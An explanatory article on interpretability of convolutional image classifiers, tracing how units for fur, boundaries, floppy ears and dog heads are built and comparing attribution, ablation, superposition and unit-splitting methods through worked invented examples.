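A curve detector responds to curved lines as well as the edges of objects, so it may respond equally to the rim of an ear and a curved stripe on a blanket. Other units in mixed3b respond more specifically to places where one object ends and another begins. Their inputs include the fifteen high-low frequency detectors of mixed3a, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth variation on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* gives typical examples from photographs, such as a hummingbird's head feathers or the mesh of a microphone against a blurred background.

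All fifteen units draw on the same two groups of units in conv2d2. The researchers identified the groups with non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of weights with a few simpler patterns. When they tested the groups with artificial patterns, one responded to fine variation and the other to coarse variation, mostly regardless of angle. The high-low frequency detectors differ in the positions of their positive and negative weights from each group.

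Suppose a detector's weights from the fine-detail group are +1 on the left and −1 on the right, and its weights from the coarse group are −1 on the left and +1 on the right. A sharply focused ear on the left and a blurred lawn on the right produce a response of 1 + 1 = 2. Equally sharp fur on both sides produces a response of 1 − 1 = 0.

A floppy ear often hangs against the dog's own cheek, so there is fur on both sides of its edge, while an upright ear usually has the background behind it. High-low frequency detectors may therefore be least useful along the part of the outline that makes an ear look floppy. There the network would need other cues, such as a shadow or a change in colour or hair direction.

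Boundary detectors combine several cues. Unit 345 in mixed3b, which detects vertical boundaries, takes input from detectors for edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines, as well as from high-low frequency detectors. Of the 20 units in mixed3b with the strongest overall connections from high-low frequency detectors, eight help detect boundaries of some kind. Negative weights from the same detectors can indicate that there is no boundary, which helps a later unit respond only where a surface continues without a break.

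These cues can cause errors. High-low frequency detectors also respond to watermark text, and to the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen, although an object ends in neither place. Combining several cues probably makes such errors less common.

The circuit also makes it harder to tell whether an ear detector is built from fur or from outlines. Fur contains fine detail, so it can excite high-low frequency detectors, which then excite boundary detectors. An ear detector could therefore depend on fur without taking any input from a fur detector. Silencing only the fur detectors in mixed3b would not reveal this contribution.

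The boundary unit mixed3b 376 responds most when one side is furry. High-low frequency detectors for the same angle have similar weights to it whichever side has the fine detail, so they can help it detect the edge of the fur but can't explain why it would respond more to fur on a particular side. That difference probably comes from other inputs, such as the fur precursors in mixed3a.

### Applying the seven tests to a floppy ear

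Olah and colleagues say that some of their tests take a lot of effort for high-level features. But researchers can produce optimized images and dataset images for any unit, and they consider even these two together quite strong evidence. The two can still leave doubt about an ear detector. In his talk, Olah asked whether an apparent dog-head detector might really respond to a snout, or to a fur texture found only on heads. He relied on the optimized image, which showed eyes, snout and fur arranged as a head. An ear has fewer distinct parts, so an optimized image of drooping fur might not show whether the ear's outline matters.

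Synthetic images of ears could answer that question, but they take much more work to make than images of curves. Researchers can draw a curve from little more than a radius and an orientation. For an ear, they need a 3D model whose fur, outline and droop they can change separately. Olah and colleagues suggest using 3D models for dog heads.

The rotation test is also harder to apply to ears, because training images rarely show upside-down dogs, so the network is unlikely to develop ten rotated ear detectors. A more useful test would turn the model dog's head from side to side or gradually raise its ear from hanging to upright, then check whether a unit for upright ears becomes active as the floppy-ear unit becomes less active.

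Olah and colleagues expect circuit-based tests to remain easy for high-level features. The calculation used to read the weights into and out of an ear unit does remain easy, since it is the same in any layer. The result is harder to interpret because many mixed3b units have no simple description.

The researchers' optimism is least convincing for hand-set weights. They expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it, even with the help of rotational symmetry. Ears mostly hang downwards, so the only similar shortcut might be the mirror symmetry between left and right, which would at best halve the work. A hand-built ear detector would also need working versions of the fur and boundary units, and would have to handle colour and texture, where the hand-built curve detectors fell short.

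## Floppy ears in a photograph of a Labrador

Researchers found floppy-ear units in InceptionV1 before anyone had published a trace of its fur or curve detectors. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) uses these units to help explain why the network labels a photograph "Labrador retriever".

A semantic dictionary lists every unit's response at a given place in the photograph, sorted by strength, and pairs each response with the image optimized to excite that unit. The reader sees pictures that resemble a floppy ear, a dog's snout or fur instead of unit numbers. The pictures also show details that a word would leave out. For example, InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear units, which seem to respond to slightly different degrees of droop, lengths of ear and surroundings.

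Two ear units may take different amounts of input from fur, so an explanation of one may not hold for the other. If someone silences one of them, the others may keep the network's answer the same. A unit in mixed4d can also respond to an ear together with the head, the collar and the sofa behind it. By the rule given earlier, the widest receptive fields grow from 171 pixels in mixed4a to 235 in mixed4b, which is already wider than the whole image.

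Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), in a short post announcing the article of the same title, write that detecting a floppy ear increases the probability the network gives to "Labrador retriever" or "beagle". This is plausible because both breeds have hanging ears, but the evidence comes from attribution, not ablation.

### Activation times gradient

The article estimates the contribution of a unit with response h to a result y as

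contribution = h × ∂y/∂h

The second factor is the gradient, the rate at which y rises as h rises. If an ear unit's response is 4, and the Labrador score rises by 0.5 for each increase of 1 in that response, the contribution is 4 × 0.5 = 2. This assumes that the score would fall at that same rate as the ear unit's response dropped to 0.

One of the diagrams compares the evidence for "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat" in a photograph of a puppy and a kitten, using the units of mixed4d. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fur unit contributes 2.0 to the Labrador score and 1.9 to the cat score, while an ear unit contributes 1.5 and −0.5. The fur unit adds more to the Labrador score, but it widens the gap between the two scores by only 0.1, while the ear unit widens it by 2.0. Fur could still be the main reason that the ear unit responded. To find out, a reader has to treat the ear unit's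 response as the result y and calculate how much earlier units contributed to it.

Between neighbouring layers, the formula reduces to the weight times the earlier response, as long as the later unit is active. If the ReLU has set the later unit to 0, the gradient is 0 too, and so are all the contributions.

### From the ear unit to earlier units

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* includes a diagram for this purpose that shows the units that contributed most to the final label, each as an icon from the semantic dictionary. Pointing at a unit shows where in the photograph it responded. Clicking on it shows the units in earlier layers that contributed most to it and the units in later layers that it supported most. A reader can start at a floppy-ear unit and look for fur among its inputs. The article leaves this exploration to the reader and does not report how much of any ear unit's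 response came from fur.

The diagram gives each unit a single number, the sum of its contributions at all positions, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. If a fur unit contributes +4 to an ear unit from the fur on the ear and −3 from the fur just below it, the total is +1 and the unit looks unimportant, even though it may be detecting where the fur ends. A map of positions would show that both places matter, but not that fur was responsible, because it would add all the units together at each place. Separating the contributions by both unit and position avoids the problem but leaves tens of thousands of numbers to read.

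The researchers therefore tried grouping units and positions that are active together. To find the groups, they applied non-negative matrix factorization to a table of one layer's responses, with a row for each position and a column for each unit. They had to find new groups for each photograph.

Groups found separately in two layers may not correspond to each other. For example, an earlier group might cover all the fur in the picture, while the later layer has one group for the ear and another for the body. To make earlier groups combine into later ones, the researchers split each response in the earlier layer among the later groups, in proportion to its contribution to each, and then grouped the parts.

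For example, suppose a fur unit responds at 3 on the ear, where it contributes +4 to the later ear group and −2 to the later snout group. The method ignores the signs and splits the 3 into 2 for the ear and 1 for the snout. On the dog's flank, the same unit might contribute only to the body group, which would then get its whole response. The factorization can then put ear fur and flank fur in different groups, although one unit detected both. But because the method ignores signs, the diagram could show ear fur as helping to form the snout group, even though its contribution to that group was negative. The researchers weren't confident in this way of matching groups and expected a better one to replace it.

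### An invented ear unit

A small invented unit shows what attribution can reveal about an ear detector and where it can mislead:

ear = ReLU(2 × fur + 3 × outline − 4)

The table compares its contributions, calculated as activation times gradient, with the effect of setting each input to 0.

| Fur | Outline | Response | Contribution of fur | Contribution of outline | Response without fur | Response without outline |
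| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both inputs are 1, attribution rates the outline one and a half times as important as fur. Yet removing either one lowers the response from 1 to 0, because neither can overcome the −4 alone. The gradient correctly predicts the effect of small changes, so lowering fur from 1 to 0.9 lowers the response from 1 to 0.8. But the response reaches 0 once fur falls to 0.5, and any further drop has no effect. The contributions add up to 5, five times the actual response, because they leave out the constant −4.

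Ablation has a similar problem with totals. Removing the fur lowers the unit's response by 1, and so does removing the outline. These drops add up to 2, although the original response was only 1, because each drop includes the effect that the two inputs produced together.

The second row shows that the unit can respond without an outline, although the first row alone suggests that it needs both fur and an outline. With fur at 3 and no outline, the unit responds at 2, twice as strongly as it did to the ear. An input can therefore be necessary in one photograph but not in another. If the fur input never rises above 2 on real images, however, fur alone can't activate the unit, and it does need an outline. Determining whether this is the case requires knowing the range of the inputs as well as the weights and the constant.

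In the third row, fur is now the more important input by both measures, though the unit is the same. The last row has some fur but no outline, and the unit doesn't respond. Attribution gives 0 for every input in that row, so we can't use it to explain why an ear unit didn't respond.

Credit can also depend on the order in which the inputs appear. If both start at 0 and fur rises to 1 first, the response stays at 0 until the outline raises it to 1, so the outline gets all the credit. If the outline rises first, fur gets all the credit. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* names this path-dependence as one way that attribution can go wrong. Integrated Gradients is a compromise that raises all the inputs together from 0 to their actual values and averages the gradient along the way. In the invented unit, the sum stays below the threshold for the first 80% of the way, so fur gets 0.2 × 2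 = 0.4 and the outline gets 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. These add up to the response of 1, but they don't show that removing either input would reduce the response to 0.

The 2018 researchers thought path-dependence was no concern between neighbouring layers because the relationship there is essentially linear. The weighted sum is linear, but the invented unit's ReLU and constant are enough to make attribution and ablation disagree, even with only one layer of weights. The fur detectors described earlier are in mixed3b, four layers before mixed4d, so a trace between them passes through several ReLUs. The researchers did find attribution between high-level features and the output much more consistent than attribution back to the pixels, and they believed path-dependence didn't dominate it. They based this on their experience with the diagrams and gave no measurements.

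They also warned that the optimized image may not fairly represent a unit with several meanings, and that other studies had found many attribution methods unreliable. The diagrams show only some aspects of a network's behaviour, so a reader can draw a wrong conclusion from correct information.

### Continuing the trace downward

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, call the 2018 work an informal proof of concept and offer a more systematic method. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the score for a class and divides it among the units of the layer before, then divides each unit's share among its own inputs, and so on down to the pixels. If a later unit j has relevance R(j), an earlier unit i receives

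R(i from j) = z(i, j) / z(j) × R(j)

where z(i, j) is i's response times its weight to j, and z(j) is the total over all inputs. Each unit hands on exactly as much relevance as it received. For the invented ear unit with both inputs at 1, fur gets 2/5 and the outline 3/5. But in their worked example for a ReLU unit, the researchers include the constant in z(j), which would make the total 1 instead of 5 and give shares of 2 and 3. The constant then accounts for the missing −4. The same response can therefore produce different shares depending on how the rule handles a constant, and in practice researchers combine several such rules in different parts of a network.

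Concept relevance propagation adds a filter to this process. At a chosen layer, it sets the relevance of every unit but one to zero, then continues down to the pixels. The pixels that receive relevance are those that affected the label through that unit. Achtibat and colleagues did this in VGG-16, another network trained on ImageNet, for units that respond to fur, eyes and snouts in a photograph of a dog. Fur mattered more for the label "dog" than the eye did, though the ordinary heatmap suggested the opposite. The eye had less relevance in total, but it looked brighter because its relevance fell on far fewer pixels. The heatmap could mislead in the same way for ears, where a sharp outline covers few pixels and fur covers many.

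To find what a unit is built from, the researchers rank the units in the layer below by the total relevance each receives from it. They can then repeat the process for the top-ranked units. Their main example is a VGG-16 unit for animals on branches. They traced it through two earlier layers using a photograph of a bee-eater, a brightly coloured bird. The strongest inputs included units for horizontal wood, for something brown and knobby, and for colourful feathers and threads. This unit combines textures with a horizontal structure, much as an ear unit might combine fur with an outline. But the graph shows only the top two inputs at each step, and the researchers note that other paths could activate the same unit.

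The result of a trace also depends on where it starts. To study how an ear detector is built, it makes sense to start from the unit's own response, which shows what activated the unit regardless of how the network used that response. A trace that starts from the score for "bee-eater" instead shows which inputs mattered for the unit's contribution to that label.

### Testing the method

The researchers tested whether the units they found affected the label. In a photograph of a safe with a watermark across it, they identified the 20 units most relevant in the area of the watermark and set them to zero one after another. The network's confidence changed, but it still recognised the safe. The units had therefore contributed to the label but didn't determine it, which the relevance scores alone couldn't have shown. One of the units also helped the network recognise whiskers on pumas and the threads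 of spider webs, so tracing it for a single class would have shown only part of its role.

They also ran a user study with 25 people for each of five explanation methods. Participants judged whether a network relied on a black border around the image. With concept relevance propagation, they recognised 89.1% of the cases where it did and 72.6% of the cases where it didn't. The next best method reached 74.9% and 52.6%, and Integrated Gradients was close to chance at 53.7% and 49.7%. Participants nevertheless rated concept relevance propagation the least clear. The study is good evidence that the method helps people notice an obvious artefact. It provides little evidence about whether a graph of a unit's inputs is correct, because the participants never had to judge one.

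The method also showed that a unit's top-activating images can suggest a misleading name. Achtibat and colleagues looked instead for the photographs in which the unit was most relevant to the label. For one VGG-16 unit, the photographs with the highest single responses mostly showed dogs' legs with long fur, but the unit was most relevant for classes such as coral reefs, scuba divers and tiger sharks, and it seemed to detect the texture of water. Another unit responded strongly to dogs with bright fur, but the network used it mainly for the keys of pianos and xylophones. A person tracing an ear could have labelled both units "fur". Still, if the water unit did respond to an ear's fur and had a large weight to the ear unit, it would help detect the ear whatever else the network used it for.

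Such traces also tend to spread out. On 200 photographs of animals, *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) found that half of the evidence from the head passed through 24 of the 512 units in a late layer, and through 65 units in an earlier layer. A diagram of only the top two or three inputs would therefore omit much of the evidence, especially closer to the pixels. These figures depend on the rule used to divide the relevance and, according to the paper, are not a causal test of the units.

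### Active units that contribute little

In a photograph of a Labrador on a furry rug, fur units would respond to both the dog and the rug, but their response to the rug might not contribute to the label. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) measured how often activity and contribution differ in this way. They ran ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They used Integrated Gradients to calculate how much units in selected blocks throughout the network contributed to the score of its top choice. They preferred this method to multiplying activation by gradient, which they found prone to noise because it uses the gradient at a single point.

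In every layer examined, fewer units contributed substantially than responded substantially, and contributions became more concentrated in later layers. Contributions could also be negative, unlike responses after a ReLU, so a strongly active unit may be lowering the score.

In early layers, units with large positive contributions in some parts of an image tended to have large negative ones in others. This tendency weakened in later layers. The researchers suggest that neighbouring edges and textures carry much of the same information, and that the network subtracts some of the repetition. Because positive and negative contributions offset each other in a unit's total, that total is least informative in early layers, which a trace from an ear to fur would have to reach.

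The researchers next looked for units that contribute together by training a sparse autoencoder on the positive contributions. This gave them groups of units called modes. They then removed the most heavily weighted units from the modes that best matched a class. For the black widow spider, removing about 2% of the units greatly reduced the network's accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. When they kept only a selection of such units, the network could still recognise black widows but little else. Across all 1,000 classes, choosing units by contribution worked better than choosing them by activity.

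These ablations are stronger evidence than the contributions. Melander and colleagues describe a contribution as a direct causal measure, but Integrated Gradients gives the invented ear unit's inputs 0.4 and 0.6, even though removing either one would reduce the unit's output by the full 1. The experiments show that contributions are a good guide to which units to remove, but not that each number equals the size of a causal effect. The modes also leave out negative contributions, so they would not include a unit for pointed tips that helps the network by inhibiting an ear unit on German shepherds.

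The researchers used class scores as the target for ResNet-50, so their results concern how units contribute to labels. In a model of the retina, they instead used the responses of single cells as targets. Someone could likewise use a floppy-ear unit's response as the target, then remove the fur units that contribute most and measure how much of the response remains.

### From one photograph to a general account

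All these methods calculate contributions for one image at a time. A result such as "fur supplied 40% of this ear unit's input" may hold for a spaniel but not for a short-haired hound, just as the invented unit's shares changed with its inputs. Averaging over many photographs of floppy ears would help, but it would still leave out photographs in which the ear unit did not activate, which show what prevents it from activating. It would also leave out photographs of fur without ears, the kind of case that showed the invented unit could activate without an outline.

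In *Decompose the Model*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2024) object that concept relevance propagation explains one class at a time, and they tried to cover the whole dataset. They took one position from each of the 50,000 validation images, favouring positions that contributed to the label, and recorded how all the units there responded. They clustered these responses at several layers of ResNet-50 and treated each cluster's centre as a feature. They then used a version of Integrated Gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to features in later layers. Because the clusters come from all the classes, two bird classes can share a feature such as "bird chest".

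One of their graphs traces a foxhound, a breed with hanging ears. The four features they illustrate in detail are a dog's body, a dog's leg, a rounded cone and an eye. The image closest to the "rounded cone" feature is a folded arm, and the feature's role became clear only from other examples and its location in the photograph. Neither fur nor an ear is among the four, but the graph displays only a few of the thousands of features in each layer. Although the features come from the whole dataset, the formula for the links between them uses the responses to a particular image, so the graph describes the network's response to that one photograph of a foxhound.

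## Dog heads facing left and right

The published trace closest to one for a floppy ear is a circuit for dog heads, which Olah and colleagues read from InceptionV1's weights. Unlike an attribution diagram, it isn't tied to a particular photograph. The circuit spans four layers, from mixed3b to mixed4c. Some of its units respond to heads facing left, others to heads facing right, and the final units to both.

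Olah and colleagues name eyes, snout, fur and tongue as the parts from which the network assembles a dog head. They don't list ears or measure how much each part contributes. The circuit therefore shows how the network puts parts together, but not whether ears come from fur.

### Two mirrored routes

A convolution applies the same weights at every position, so one set of weights can detect a left-facing head anywhere in the picture. Convolution doesn't do the same for mirror images, so the network has to learn right-facing heads separately. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that rotated copies of a feature become less prominent in the middle layers of InceptionV1, while mirrored pairs become common. Its examples include pairs of dog snout detectors.

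In the dog-head circuit, the two routes run side by side for three layers, with corresponding units for each direction. At each step, the units on one route inhibit those on the other. The network then combines the routes in units that either route can excite, which Olah and colleagues call "unioning over cases".

In an earlier version of the article, Olah and colleagues linked the main diagram to 14 units (two in mixed3b, four in mixed4a, six in mixed4b and two in mixed4c) but didn't label the role of each one. A second diagram shows four mixed4a units feeding mixed4b 418, so at least one merger seems to happen before the circuit's last layer. Three of those four inputs also appear in the main diagram. The fourth is unit 235 in one diagram and 325 in the other, possibly because two digits were swapped. The discrepancy matters to anyone looking up the weights.

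The image optimized to activate a unit that responds to dog heads facing either way has impossible geometry, though Olah and colleagues still find it very informative. They call such a unit multifaceted because it responds to different-looking cases of one thing. Polysemantic units instead respond to unrelated things. For example, one unit in mixed4e responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

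### What mutual inhibition does

An invented circuit shows the effect of the negative weights. Let l be the evidence for a left-facing head at one place in the image and r the evidence for a right-facing head there:

left = ReLU(l − r)

right = ReLU(r − l)

head = left + right

The last column of the table gives the response of a simpler unit that just adds l and r.

| l | r | left | right | head | l + r |
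| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The head unit computes |l − r|, where l and r are the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head. Either view alone activates the unit, but equal evidence for both cancels out. Olah and colleagues therefore describe the circuit as having some XOR-like properties, since XOR (exclusive or) is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Complex Gabor detectors, near the network's input, use the same kind of formula to detect an edge regardless of which side is lighter.

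The cancellation is useful because some evidence for a head doesn't indicate which way it faces. A patch of fur can raise l and r equally, and the subtraction cancels the fur's effect. A unit that added l and r would count the fur twice.

Real inhibition is unlikely to be this exact. If each route subtracts only half of the other's response, evidence of 3 for each view leaves 1.5 on each route, and the merged response is 3, the same as for one view alone. A second round of inhibition lowers each route to 0.75, for a merged response of 1.5, while a single view still gives 3. So even weak inhibition can produce XOR-like behaviour if it happens at more than one step.

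Repeating the inhibition also helps when the evidence is mixed. At the same half strength, evidence of 3 for left and 2 for right becomes 2 and 0.5 after one step, then 1.75 and 0 after the next, so a slight lead for left becomes a clear decision. Olah and colleagues say that the inhibition sharpens the contrast between the routes, which fits this calculation, but they don't report its strength.

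The network repeats the calculation at every position, so two dogs facing each other each activate the head unit at their own position if they are far enough apart. Conflicting evidence cancels out only when it falls within the area covered by the same grid of weights.

### Where the head has to be

Some units respond to a head together with a neck. The diagram shows two head units in mixed4a feeding two such units in mixed4b, one for each direction. Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, explains the weights for the right-facing pair. A right-facing head with a long snout excites the head-and-neck unit if the head is on the right, where it should be on a dog facing that way.

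With invented weights of +1 in the right column of the grid and 0 elsewhere, a head response of 2 on the right contributes 2, and the same response on the left contributes nothing. The left-facing unit has the mirror image of this grid. If T swaps each unit for its mirror partner, and x and y are the horizontal and vertical offsets in the grid, perfect symmetry would mean

W(a → b, x, y) = W(T(a) → T(b), −x, y)

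Someone who has read the weights of one route could then predict those of the other. But Olah and colleagues warn that members of such families may not be exact copies, and that one unit may have slightly different connections or a small exception, so both routes still need checking.

A unit that accepts both directions is its own mirror partner, so the equation requires its weights from left-facing heads to be the mirror image of its weights from right-facing heads. The published diagram shows this flip. The regions with positive weights extend from the centre in different directions, so that the snouts meet at the same point. A left-facing dog's snout is to the left of the middle of its head, so the head has to be somewhat to the right of centre for the snout to land in the centre, and a right-facing head has to be somewhat to the left.

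The merged unit therefore keeps the snout in one place but discards the direction of the head. On a dog in profile, the ear is behind the snout, to the right if the dog faces left and to the left if it faces right. The merged response alone doesn't indicate which side the ear should be on, so a later unit would also need input from the separate routes to determine this.

A pair of units also uses position and inhibition to detect a person beside an animal. One unit responds when the person is on the left, and the other when the person is on the right. Human detectors excite each unit on the side where the person should be and inhibit it on the other side. Other detectors, mainly for dogs, do the opposite.

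### A head or a jumble of parts

The network could have handled both directions much more simply, with a unit that has equal positive weights from eyes, fur and snout at every position. That unit would respond to a head facing either way, but also to the same parts in the wrong places. Olah and colleagues contrast this alternative with what the network learned, and were somewhat surprised that training had produced anything more sophisticated.

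The weights are hard to reconcile with a pure jumble detector. Such a detector would not need to inhibit one head direction while responding to the other, to respond to a head only on the correct side of the neck, or to have weights that flip with the direction of the head.

But the more direct connections, which bypass both routes, could restore some of the behaviour that the two routes prevent. If a direct connection adds 0.5 × (l + r) to the invented head unit, its response to one view rises from 3 to 4.5, and its response to equal evidence for both views rises from 0 to 3. The unit would still respond more strongly to a head with a clear direction, but it would also respond to the mixture. Olah and colleagues mention the direct connections only in a footnote and don't give their strength, so we can't tell from the weights they show how well the real unit tolerates misplaced parts.

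### Testing the circuit

The original article supports its account of the circuit with weights, optimized images and photographs. Olah and colleagues planned a later article that would analyze the circuit in depth and test it by editing the weights. If the two-route explanation is right, removing part of the route for one direction should mainly affect the network's response to heads facing that direction.

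Olah reported one such edit in his June 2020 talk (CVPR, 2020), three months after the article. When the researchers removed the detector for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals facing right. This is an ablation, but Olah's slides don't include the number of images, the size of the effect, or the results for animals facing left. If accuracy had fallen equally for those, the edit would show only that the unit was important.

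The edit also doesn't test mutual inhibition. In the invented circuit, removing the right unit lowers the response to a right-facing head from 3 to 0 and leaves the response to a left-facing head at 3. With the right unit restored, removing only the negative weights turns the head unit into the simple sum in the last column of the table, which still gives 3 for either view alone. Inhibition would therefore change the response only to images with evidence for both directions. An experimenter could test for it by blending a profile with its mirror image and comparing the head unit's response before and after deleting the negative weights.

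The planned in-depth article doesn't seem to have appeared. Distill's index of the Circuits thread lists nine articles, none of them devoted to dog heads. The December 2020 article on equivariance shows the circuit's merger in a single diagram, and Olah described the same connections again in 2023. Both accounts come from the same group of researchers, and neither is a replication.

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication either. The closest work is on the sparse-autoencoder circuit mentioned in connection with fur. That circuit also merges left-facing and right-facing animals, but the work includes no test of whether one direction inhibits the other.

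*Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* reports related evidence from other convolutional networks, which were trained to recognise objects. Units in their fully connected layers, which come after the convolutions, respond similarly to left and right profiles of faces, as do neurons in one face-selective area of the macaque brain. This makes it more believable that networks treat mirrored views alike. It doesn't show that they do so through two competing routes, because a jumble detector would also respond similarly to both profiles.

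The names of the units are another weak point. In his 2023 talk, Olah compared optimized images to variable names in a computer program, and the weights to the code. Checking a name means tracing the unit's inputs back another layer, if necessary all the way to the pixels. For the dog heads, researchers would have to find out what the mixed3b units respond to. If a supposed head detector responded only to a snout pointing right, the circuit would still have two routes, but it would be combining snouts rather than heads.

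### Recording inhibition and position for an ear

Units for hanging and upright ears could also inhibit each other. Suppose a unit for hanging ears computes ReLU(h − u), where h is the evidence for a hanging ear and u the evidence for an upright one. On a spaniel, fur adds 2 to both, and the outline adds another 3 to h, so the response is 5 − 2 = 3. Without the fur, it is 3 − 0 = 3. Removing the fur changes nothing because fur adds as much inhibition as excitation. A diagram that showed only positive connections would make fur look important to this unit, since fur supplies 2 of the 5 points of excitation.

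Expanded weights can create the opposite error, as they do for the boundary detectors in mixed3b. In the two-route circuit, l has a weight of +1 to the left unit and −1 to the right unit, and both units have a weight of +1 to the head unit. The expanded weight from l to the head unit is therefore 1 − 1 = 0, and so is the one from r, even though l and r can each activate the head unit alone. *Visualizing Weights* adds that an image of what all the weights at one position jointly detect can't capture a position that responds to several very different things. Such an image could therefore also blur left and right heads together.

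An ear trace therefore has to keep the sign and grid position of each connection, and follow the separate cases until they merge. Some automatic methods discard part of this information. It could be especially important for the floppy-ear units in mixed4d, which come after the dog-head circuit and could take input from it. A right-facing head might excite an ear unit behind the snout and inhibit it in front, with left and right mirrored for a left-facing head. If so, the network would be using the head to find the ear, and a search for only fur and outlines would miss part of the explanation. The weights that would confirm or rule this out are public, but no published trace includes them.

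## A car feature stored in dog neurons

Each unit in the dog-head circuit seems to stand for one thing, which is why researchers could read the circuit from its weights. *Zoom In* also describes a circuit where this stops being true. In mixed4c, InceptionV1 has a unit that detects cars. Olah and colleagues found that windows excite it at the top of its grid of weights and wheels excite it at the bottom. In the next layer, mixed4d, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect other things, especially dogs, instead of keeping a unit for cars alone.

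Olah and colleagues call this superposition: the network stores a feature across several units that also represent other features. This produces polysemantic units, which respond to unrelated things. The network had already separated cars from dogs in mixed4c and mixed them afterwards, so Olah and colleagues regard polysemantic units as deliberate in some sense, presumably because sharing units leaves more of them for important tasks. The circuit is good evidence that the network could keep cars separate, but weaker evidence about why it didn't, since the article doesn't test whether a network with more units would have kept cars and dogs apart.

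The floppy-ear units described earlier are also in mixed4d, so a trace that starts from one of them could lead back to windows and wheels.

### Twenty-five connections in one

If two units have five meanings each, a single connection between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings. Adding a third unit with five meanings gives 125 possible paths through the three.

Suppose one unit responds to dogs and cars, and a later unit responds to floppy ears and headlights. A positive weight between them could help the network use dogs to detect floppy ears, or cars to detect headlights. It also connects cars to floppy ears and dogs to headlights, and other weights may have to cancel those effects. The positions of the weights don't separate the four pairs either, because all four share one grid.

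### Three features in two units

An invented example shows how two units can store three features. Unit 1 mainly detects floppy ears, and unit 2 mainly detects upright ears. A floppy ear gives responses of 2 and 0, an upright ear gives 0 and 2, and a car gives 2 and 2. If u1 and u2 are the two responses, three units in the next layer can recover the features:

floppy = ReLU(u1 − u2)

upright = ReLU(u2 − u1)

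car = ReLU(u1 + u2 − 2)

| At one position in the image | u1 | u2 | floppy | upright | car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Floppy ear | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Upright ear | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Car | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Car, with unit 1 set to 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Floppy ear and car | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Floppy ear and upright ear | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The first three rows are exactly right. But someone who traced the inputs to the later car unit would find weights of +1 from both a floppy-ear detector and an upright-ear detector, and might conclude that the network builds its concept of a car from ears. Ablation would also be confusing, because setting unit 1 to zero removes the response to floppy ears, as expected, but also makes the network respond to a car as if it were an upright ear.

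The last two rows show why the features must rarely occur together. A floppy ear and a car at the same position double the car response. A floppy ear and an upright ear give the same two numbers as a car, so no later unit could distinguish the two cases. Confusion is less likely when a car and a dog in the same photograph affect different positions, though a dog leaning out of a car window might still cause it. The strength of a feature also matters, because an ear that gave responses of 4 and 0 would register as a car at 2.

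A layer with only two units has unusually little room for separate feature directions. How much two features interfere depends on the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the example, the cosine between a car and either ear is 0.71. A layer with n units has room for only n perpendicular directions, but Olah and colleagues note that it can fit exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.1, a feature at strength 5 adds only 0.5 to a reading of the other. Many such errors could still add up, so the scheme depends on few features being active at once.

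### Splitting a unit by its inputs

If a unit responds to both dogs and cars, different earlier units probably excite it in each case. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *PURE* to split one unit into several "virtual" units. They collected the 100 ImageNet test images that most strongly activated the unit. For each image, they used activation times gradient to calculate how much every unit in the layer below had contributed. They then grouped these lists of contributions with k-means, which assigns each list to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. Each centre became a virtual unit. They assigned a new image to a virtual unit by calculating its contributions and finding the closest centre.

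Suppose four earlier units detect fur, snouts, wheels and windows. A dog image might produce contributions of 3, 2, 0 and 0, and a car image 0, 0, 2 and 3. The polysemantic unit's response is 5 in both cases, but the two lists are far apart, so k-means puts them in different groups.

Dreyer and colleagues applied the method to the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50 and of two related networks with 34 and 101 layers. It separated hairy dogs from mazes in one unit and lipstick from boars in another. To score the groups, the researchers cropped each photograph to the part that had activated the unit and measured visual similarity with CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. Good groups contain photographs that look like each other and unlike those in other groups.

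By this measure, PURE did better than an existing method that groups images by all the responses in the unit's own layer. It did almost as well as grouping the cropped photographs directly with DINOv2, a large image network trained without labels. A unit for vegetation on the horizon shows why grouping by contributions helped. The layer's other responses changed when a photograph also contained an aeroplane or a boat, while the contributions to this unit depended mostly on what had activated it.

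The evidence is encouraging, but CLIP measures whether photographs look alike, not whether the network uses them in the same way. Dreyer and colleagues call for tests with people or in controlled settings. The method can also split a unit that has only one meaning. For example, a unit for dog heads facing either way has different inputs for each direction, so PURE could divide it in two. Because the researchers used only the strongest images, they could also have missed a weak second meaning.

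PURE has a more basic limitation for the car circuit. It could split each dog unit in mixed4d into a dog part and a car part, but the car feature would still be spread across several car parts, and somebody would have to work out which ones belong together.

### Replacing units with learned features

Sparse autoencoders instead look for features across a whole layer. If x is the list of a layer's responses at one position, the autoencoder approximates it as

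x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

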